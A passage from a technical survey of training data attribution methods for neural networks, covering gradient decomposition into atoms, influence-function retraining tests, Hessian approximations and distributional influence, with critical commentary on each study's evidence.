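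A penalty of 0.1 is high enough to exclude most chance matches, because two random directions in 6,800 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.012. But raising the penalty also removes real connections. At 0.6, the query would no longer use atom one, and the atoms would show no link between the two documents. The number of atoms a document seems to involve therefore depends partly on the penalty.

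Scaling every vector to length one makes documents that the model already fits well count as much as any other. Otherwise, their gradients would be short and would barely affect which atoms the method finds. The scaling helps if the model fitted these documents by learning the behaviour under study. However, a very short gradient may point in a direction that is mostly irrelevant detail, and scaling makes that detail as prominent as a strong training signal. An atom can also look important because many documents use it, even if none of them has much influence.

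### What the atoms represented

The researcher ranked the atoms by coherence and described each of the top 50 after reading the 20 documents that used it most strongly. The table gives a selection.

| Rank | Description | Coherence | Documents using the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivia with one-word or numeric answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 3 | Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
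| 4 | Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| 9 | Code, translations and set operations | 0.298 | 49 |
| 16 | Code in several languages | 0.201 | 25 |
| 23 | Essays and other long texts | 0.154 | 45 |
| 38 | Refusal when the input is unclear | 0.111 | 47 |
| 41 | Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 143 |

Most atoms correspond to types of task rather than topics. The yes/no atom, for instance, covers questions on many subjects. This is useful because a search for similar wording would probably not group these questions together.

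Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 had one above 0.1. The other 457 did not, so we can learn little about a typical atom from the clearest examples. At least 430 of the 5,000 documents use none of the 43 atoms, because the document counts for these atoms add up to only 4,570, even when a document is counted once for each atom it uses.

An atom with a low coherence score may still be meaningful. Suppose two documents each have a coefficient of 0.3 on an atom and otherwise have nothing in common. The atom contributes only $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ to the cosine between their gradients. If coherence depends on how similar the whole gradients are, a real but small shared influence will score badly. Polygenic documents, which involve several skills, are likely to have many such influences.

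Coherence may also depend on answer length. Four of the top five atoms cover trivia, yes/no questions, arithmetic and classification, which usually have short answers. The gradient of a one-word answer comes from very few predicted tokens, while an essay's gradient sums over hundreds, many of them specific to its subject. Two essays can therefore use the same skill and still have quite different gradients.

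The threshold of 0.1 also does not separate clear atoms from unclear ones. The ninth atom mixes code, translations and set operations, while an atom for summarising and paraphrasing scored only 0.088. Several atoms overlap. Two are for correcting grammar, and at least five involve code. As with NPEFF, a larger or smaller dictionary might divide these behaviours differently.

Reading an atom's top documents is also weaker evidence than Matena and Raffel's test of NPEFF, in which judges saw real groups mixed with random ones. People can often find a common theme in 20 short instructions, especially when they expect one.

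### Steering the model with atoms

If an atom represents a behaviour, changing the weights along it should make the behaviour more or less common. To do this, we first have to convert the atom back into a direction in the weights, and the influence formula suggests two candidates. One is the gradient that the atom represents, found by multiplying each entry of the atom by the square root of its curvature. The other is the parameter shift that training on such a gradient would cause, found by dividing each entry by the same square root and reversing the sign.

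The gradient and the predicted shift can have very different directions. With curvatures of 4 and 0.25, the atom $(0.71, 0.71)$ corresponds to the gradient $(1.41, 0.35)$. Without damping, the predicted shift is $(-0.35, -1.41)$. With its sign reversed, the shift has a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the gradient. A step against the gradient lowers the loss fastest for its length, but the shift better predicts the effect of giving the documents extra weight.

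The researcher tried to steer five behaviours. The share of responses with bulleted lists rose from 33% to 94%, and the share with systematic refusals fell from 50% to 0%. According to the write-up, all five behaviours could be reduced to near zero, but in the results code remained at 28%, possibly because several atoms involve code and a step along one leaves the others in place.

Coherence did not predict the large effects on lists and refusals. The atom for bulleted lists ranked only 41st in coherence, and the one for refusing unclear requests ranked 38th. Documents with bulleted lists can be about anything, so their gradients may have little in common apart from the direction that produces the format. An atom can then control the behaviour well even though its documents differ in most other ways.

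The two refusal atoms among the top 50 are about missing or unclear input, where the model might reply "Please provide the input", not about harmful requests. A model that never refuses in these cases may be inventing the missing input, which would often be worse than asking for it.

The researcher detected the behaviours with regular expressions, which match patterns in text. They can detect a bulleted list, but they can't show whether the list answers the question. They are even less informative when a behaviour disappears, because a damaged model that produced only nonsense would also have a refusal rate of 0%. The rise in bulleted lists is therefore stronger evidence than the fall in refusals, since random damage is unlikely to produce a specific format.

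A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much of each effect depends on the atom. It would also help to measure unrelated behaviours after each step, as Chrisman and colleagues did when they moved toy networks along L3D's components.

Even with these checks, steering would show only that the direction controls the behaviour in the finished model, not that the documents using the atom taught the model that behaviour. Gemma-3 4B IT could already write lists and code before this fine-tuning, so the documents may have adjusted existing abilities. To test whether an atom's documents taught the behaviour, researchers would have to remove them, fine-tune again and measure whether the behaviour changed more than after removing the same number of random documents.

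### Decomposing gradients in image generators

*ELROND* (Skierś, Trzciński and Deja, 2026) did compare learned directions with random ones, but in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The aim was to find the ways a model can vary its images of a single concept, such as a dog.

They generated 10,000 images from the same prompt and chose pairs at random. For each pair, they added noise to one image, had the model predict the clean version, and measured the squared difference between this prediction and the other image. The gradient of this difference shows how to change the concept's embedding, the vector that represents its word in the prompt, so that the model's prediction moves from one image toward the other. They collected 30,000 gradients for each concept and decomposed them with PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

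Adding one of the resulting directions to the embedding changed the images about three times as much as adding a random direction of the same length. For dogs, the average perceptual distance from the original images was 0.223 for the learned directions and 0.073 for the random ones. Some of this difference is expected, because the decomposition is designed to find directions that account for much of the gradients. The comparison doesn't show that each direction represents a single visual attribute, and Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some may not be interpretable.

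They also compare sparse directions from an autoencoder with perpendicular directions from PCA, both learned from the same gradients, which is rarely done. They used each set to restore variety to a faster version of the model, whose images had become repetitive, and measured how far its images were from the original model's. For dogs, the distance fell from 50.25 to 25.13 with the autoencoder's directions and to 32.95 with PCA's. The autoencoder did better for all five concepts, and for monsters PCA's directions slightly increased the distance.

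These gradients are with respect to an input embedding, not the model's weights, and the model generated the images. The directions therefore describe what the model can produce and cannot be traced to training examples.

### Clustering gradients to train separate adapters

Like Gradient Atoms, *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) works with training gradients. It groups examples to avoid interference, where examples in a mixed dataset push the parameters in conflicting directions, and tests the groups by training on them.

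They first trained a LoRA adapter on 5% of the data. Without this step, the gradient for $A$ would be zero for every example, because LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$. They used SVD and K-means on a small set of gradients to choose the number of clusters and their starting centres. They then processed the full dataset in batches, assigning each gradient to the centre with the highest cosine similarity and updating the centres after each batch. This let them use the adapter's full gradients without storing them all. Finally, they trained a separate adapter on each cluster and a small classifier that chooses an adapter for each new prompt.

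The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B, in percent, on a mixture of four kinds of data and on two sets of maths problems.

| How the data was divided | Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all the data | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| Random groups | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| Clusters of compressed gradients | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 |
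| Clusters of full gradients | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Random groups did worse than a single adapter, so the gain did not come just from having more adapters. Clusters of full gradients also beat clusters of text embeddings on every test, which suggests that gradients contain information about training that the text's meaning does not. In a separate test on 500 pairs of sentences, Sridharan and colleagues found little correlation between embedding similarity and gradient similarity.

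Sridharan and colleagues attribute the difference in results from the earlier method, which used compressed gradients, to information lost in compression. But the earlier method also combined several adapters for each prompt instead of choosing one, so either change could explain the result.

Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They claim that the gradients within each cluster vary no more than those in the whole dataset, but the rule they cite limits only the average variance across clusters. Suppose 98 gradients are $(1, 0)$ and the other two are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 10)$. Grouping them by direction puts the last two in a cluster with a variance of about 20, while the variance of the whole dataset is about 1.

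The clusters in the mixed dataset only partly matched its sources. One combined programming words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", while others consisted mainly of children's stories or financial terms. Each example could join only one cluster, so a document with coefficients $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ would go to the cluster for the first skill, and the adapter for the second skill would never train on it.

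## Retraining tests of influence estimates

Splitting an influence score into directions is only useful if the score is accurate. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributed this to errors in the inverse Hessian, models that had not converged, and changes in parameters that did not reliably correspond to changes in behaviour. Later experiments with retrained models found better but uneven results.

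### Training with and without a phenomenon

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences that taught a model a particular construction or fact. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and remove the sentences that contain it from the training data.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, starting from the same initial weights.
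3. Test both models on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs where the full model prefers the correct sentence and the filtered model does not.
4. Rank training sentences by their influence on each of these pairs, and measure what share of the top ten contain the property. This share is called precision at 10.

The experiments used GPT-2 architectures with 125 million and 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They ranked a sample of 5 million training sentences.

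The study covered four constructions. Two were reflexives, such as "himself", and negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which usually need a negation. The other two were "there" sentences with quantifiers ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars") and questions that keep "which" next to its noun ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?").

The table shows accuracy for the models trained on the most data, in percent. Guessing would give 50%.

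| Construction | Full data | Filtered data | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 of 1,000 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 of 100 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 of 1,000 |
| "Which" questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 of 1,000 |

In a hand-labelled sample, the filter for "there" sentences found 78% of them, so the model trained on the filtered data still saw some. The filter for "which" questions found only 62%, and 38% of the sentences it selected were not examples of the construction, so some sentences counted as correct results for "which" questions are mistakes.

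Filtering the training data can also distort the test. A standard benchmark pairs "Many skateboards also roll" with the ungrammatical "Many skateboards ever roll". A model trained without the word "ever" assigns the second sentence an especially low probability, so it can score higher than a model trained on all the data without having learned the rule. Sindlinger and colleagues switched to a different set of pairs for this reason.

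For facts, they considered only those whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings of the question. They removed sentences that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions.

Removing these sentences lowered accuracy slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% for models trained on the openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for those trained on Wikipedia. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had learned, but it also got 158 right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" can help a model choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because it takes away a competing answer. They trained each model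 only once, so random variation between training runs could also explain some of the changes in both directions. We can therefore be less sure that the facts they kept depend on the removed sentences than that the grammatical pairs do.

### How often influence found the right sentences

GradSim ignores curvature, while TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher matrix computed from compressed gradients. In this test, GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC all compress the gradients and scale them to length one, so the scores are cosines, as in Gradient Atoms.

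In the main test, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence $s^-$ from its influence on the correct one $s^+$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-).$$

Here a positive $I$ means the training sentence helps. A sentence about boys getting hurt might help both versions of "The boy hurt himself" equally, and the subtraction would remove it from the ranking. The table gives precision at 10, in percent, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

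| Construction | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Which" questions | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but precision was at most 35% for the openly licensed text and 26% for Wikipedia.

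Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a search algorithm that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It had 100% precision for reflexives and matched the best influence method for "which" questions, but did worse on everything else. A word search was bound to find the reflexive sentences because the two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, and the filter had selected sentences by looking for those pronouns.

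BM25's poor result on facts is also partly due to the test. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction "Paris" no longer affects BM25's ranking. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences for the correct statement alone. The result therefore doesn't show that influence functions are better than keyword search at finding the source of a fact.

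Outside such tests, researchers rarely have an incorrect counterpart for each output they want to explain. Ranking sentences for the correct version alone, without the subtraction, gave similar results for "there" sentences, "which" questions and facts, but much lower precision for reflexives and negative polarity items.

The amount of training data made only a modest difference for most constructions, but for reflexives, precision was significantly higher in the models trained on less data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking finds the examples the model learned from. With 68 million tokens, removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%, so there is little sign that the full model had learned the rule from them.

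Sindlinger and colleagues also found that precision was higher on the pairs that depended on the removed sentences than on the other pairs, under almost every definition of learning they tried. They take this as evidence that influence is connected to learning. But the difference was small for reflexives and "which" questions. For these constructions, the scores may mostly reflect sensitivity (which sentences use the same parameters as the query) rather than influence.

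### What the other high-scoring sentences had in common

Most of the high-scoring sentences outside the target set had something in common with the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model connect "boy" with masculine pronouns. For negative polarity items, some sentences had either a negation or a polarity item, but not both.

Sindlinger and colleagues call these sentences indirectly relevant. That is plausible, because in earlier work they cite, models learned a rare construction from related ones after researchers had removed every direct example. But they did not retrain a model without the related sentences, so we don't know whether those sentences helped.

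Among the high-scoring sentences that did contain the target construction, 96.3% of those with reflexives and 79.0% of those with negative polarity items used the same word or phrase as the query. Another 17.4% of the negative polarity sentences used a different item, such as "ever" when the query had "at all". The ranking therefore rarely showed one reflexive pronoun supporting another.

For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Others contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country or no country. Sentences about one entity don't state the fact, but they could still affect the answer, for example by making a city's name more likely in general.

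About 22% of the results were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length one. If each token in a text contributes a gradient of length one, all at right angles, and one of them matches the query exactly, the text's dot product with the query is 1 however long the text is. The cosine, which is the dot product after scaling, falls from 0.5 for a text of four tokens to 0.1 for one of 100.

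Gradient Atoms scales its gradients in the same way, so its atoms may also give short documents too much weight.

### Which curvature approximation costs most accuracy

Precision at 10 measures whether influence finds sentences with a known property, but not whether it predicts the effect of removing them. The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Kreer and colleagues also used, tests this prediction directly. It is the rank correlation between the results of retraining on random subsets of the data and the predictions made by summing the influence of the examples in each subset.

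Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, used this score to compare the approximations that lead from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. For each setting they trained 5,000 more models, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 subsets.

To measure the error of an approximate Hessian $\hat H$, they inverted it, applied the result to a training gradient $g$, and then multiplied by the true Hessian. A perfect approximation would return the original gradient, so the error is

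$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}g-g\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

averaged over the training examples. The table shows how much each approximation contributed in a network with eight layers. The number before the slash is its share of the total error, and the number after it is its share of the total fall in LDS, both in percent.

| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 3.5 / 71.6 | 2.6 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
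| Ignore curvature between layers | 6.7 / 13.1 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 8.3 / 47.0 |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | 29.6 / −2.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 50.7 / 8.7 |
| Replace EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's | 60.2 / 17.6 | 58.1 / 24.0 | 41.0 / 39.2 |

More accurate approximations of the Hessian generally gave better influence estimates. But the approximation that added the most error was often not the one that lowered LDS the most. After ten epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5% of the approximation error but 71.6% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring curvature between layers caused the largest fall in LDS.

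Hong and colleagues state in their summary that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the loss of accuracy. Their results support this for the error in most settings, but not for the loss of accuracy, because the eigenvalues caused at most 46% of the fall in LDS in any setting they report.

They found that curvature between layers grew strongly with the depth of the network, which makes separate influence scores for each layer less reliable in deep models. The eigenvectors that K-FAC and EK-FAC both use also matched the true eigenvectors less well in deeper networks.

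The networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001 instead of damping it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the flattest directions or about transformers.

Sindlinger and colleagues found almost no benefit from correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues, as EK-FAC does. In a smaller comparison on 500,000 sentences, average precision was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC with the same compression method. Damping could explain part of the difference from Hong and colleagues' results. Hong and colleagues used no damping, while Sindlinger and colleagues added a tenth of the average eigenvalue to every eigenvalue, which hides errors in the small ones.

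Precision at 10 is also a coarse measure. Sindlinger and colleagues tested another version of the calculation that approximates each query's gradient with a low-rank matrix. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other versions, yet its precision was at most 6 percentage points below the best. This check used only 16 pairs for each construction, but it suggests that two methods can find the target construction about equally often while ranking many individual sentences differently.

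Wang and colleagues tested their ASTRA solver on larger networks, where it had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all the tests. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores from several trained models. For a convolutional image classifier, the averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers.

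These results partly answer the criticism from 2024 by showing that errors in the inverse Hessian made influence functions less accurate and that more computation can reduce those errors. But the only language model in the comparison was GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, and even that required retraining 1,000 models. A rank correlation of 0.5 also leaves three quarters of the variance in the ranks unexplained.

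The LDS cannot test how influence is divided into directions, because any set of components that adds up to the same scores gives the same predictions about retraining, whether or not the components describe real changes in the model. Testing the division would require comparing the parameters of the retrained models or intervening on one component at a time.

### What influence means when retraining is random

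Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose removing an example raises a query's loss by 0.01 on average, but the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. After 50 runs with the example and 50 without it, the standard error of the difference in mean loss is 0.02, twice the size of the effect. This is one reason researchers remove large subsets when they test influence estimates.

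Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat this randomness as part of what influence should measure. They define an example's influence as the difference between two distributions of results, one from training with the example and the other from training without it. Researchers can measure the difference in several ways:

- mean influence is the change in the average result;
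- variance influence is the change in how much the results vary;
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

For example, suppose a query's loss is 1 in every run that includes a training example. Without the example, it is 0 in half the runs and 2 in the other half. The mean influence is zero, so a method that predicts only the average would estimate no effect, but removing the example raises the variance from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two loss distributions, in the version that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, is also 1.

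The results were similar for networks trained on a simple curve-fitting task. The example with the largest mean influence was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the latter changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. On MNIST, some training examples were predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

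To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every step of training. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as the example $z$ loses weight. If the model trains on the full dataset at each step, with step size $\eta$, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\, g_{z,t},$$

where $H_t$ and $g_{z,t}$ are the Hessian and the example's gradient at that step. The last term adds the direct effect of giving the example less weight. The other term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which curvature gradually reduces.

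If the Hessian and gradient stayed constant, $r_t$ would settle at $H^{-1}g_z$, the parameter shift that the influence function predicts for removing weight from $z$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version of this link under certain assumptions, including that training lasts long enough, but without requiring the loss to be convex. Their result justifies influence functions without relying on a single best setting of the parameters, which helps answer the objection that neural networks don't meet the original assumptions.

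How long is enough depends on the curvature. In the constant case, the shift along a direction with curvature $h$ after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

times the gradient in that direction. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, a direction with curvature 4 reaches its final value of 0.25. A direction with curvature 0.01 reaches only 9.5, although the undamped influence function predicts 100. As with an iterative solver that stops early, the effect is close to that of damping, here $1/(\eta T) = 0.1$, which would give 9.1. For flat directions, some damping can therefore be a more accurate description of a limited training run than the undamped formula.

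Randomness is also a problem for methods that look for parameter directions. Wang and colleagues could average influence scores from several models because each score is a single number. But two models can learn the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the same weight can have a different role in each. Averaging their parameter directions would then be meaningless. Researchers would first have to match components between the models, for example by comparing which examples involve each component.

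### Few examples and few gradient entries

Other methods rely on the two kinds of sparsity that do not involve directions. STRIDE, from June 2026, assumes that only a few training examples matter for a given query, and recovers them by perturbing subsets of the data. The general form of this kind of problem is

$$y_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\,s_i + \text{noise},$$

where $y_j$ is the change in the query's result after perturbing subset $j$, $a_{ji}$ is 1 if example $i$ is in that subset and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the example's unknown influence. There are usually far more examples than subsets, so many sets of influences fit the measurements. Assuming that most of the influences are zero makes it possible to choose between them.

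Suppose there are eight training examples, only one of which matters, with an influence of 1. Three subsets are enough to find it: examples 5 to 8, examples 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the even-numbered examples. If the results change by 1, 0 and 1, the influential example is example 6. But if examples 3 and 6 each have an influence of 1, the results change by 1, 1 and 1, the same as for example 8 alone. When more examples matter than the method assumes, it can attribute influence to an example that had none.

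The evidence that only a few examples matter is mixed. For some queries in Grosse and colleagues' study, the top 1% of texts accounted for only a small part of the positive influence. The retraining results for facts also suggest that a short list of texts can leave out much of what matters. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences from Wikipedia, the model trained on the filtered text still gave the right answer for 398 of the 659 facts that the full model had learned. Some of these answers may be good guesses, but others could depend on sentences spread widely through the data.

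GraSS (2025) uses a different kind of sparsity to compress gradients with less computation. Many entries in a gradient can be zero, and a program can skip them. The gradient for a weight is the product of an input and an output gradient, so if 900 of a layer's 1,000 inputs are zero on an example, at least 90% of the layer's million gradient entries are zero too. Compressing only the remaining entries takes about a tenth of the multiplications.

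Neither assumption implies that an example involves few directions. Even if one training text is responsible for almost all the influence on a query, its gradient and the query's may overlap along hundreds of curvature eigenvectors. Conversely, 1,000 texts may each have a small influence through the same direction, in which case the list of important texts is long but a single component describes how they all affect the query.

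The number of zeros in each gradient also does not determine how many directions are needed to describe a set of gradients. The gradients $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$ each have only one non-zero entry, but describing them all takes four directions. Gradients proportional to $(1,1,1,1)$ have no zero entries, but one direction is enough to describe any number of them.

Compression can also make the directions harder to recover. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 by 64 numbers, or 0.4% of the entries for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. These numbers are enough to compute influence scores, but recovering a full parameter direction from them would require an extra assumption, as it does in NPEFF.
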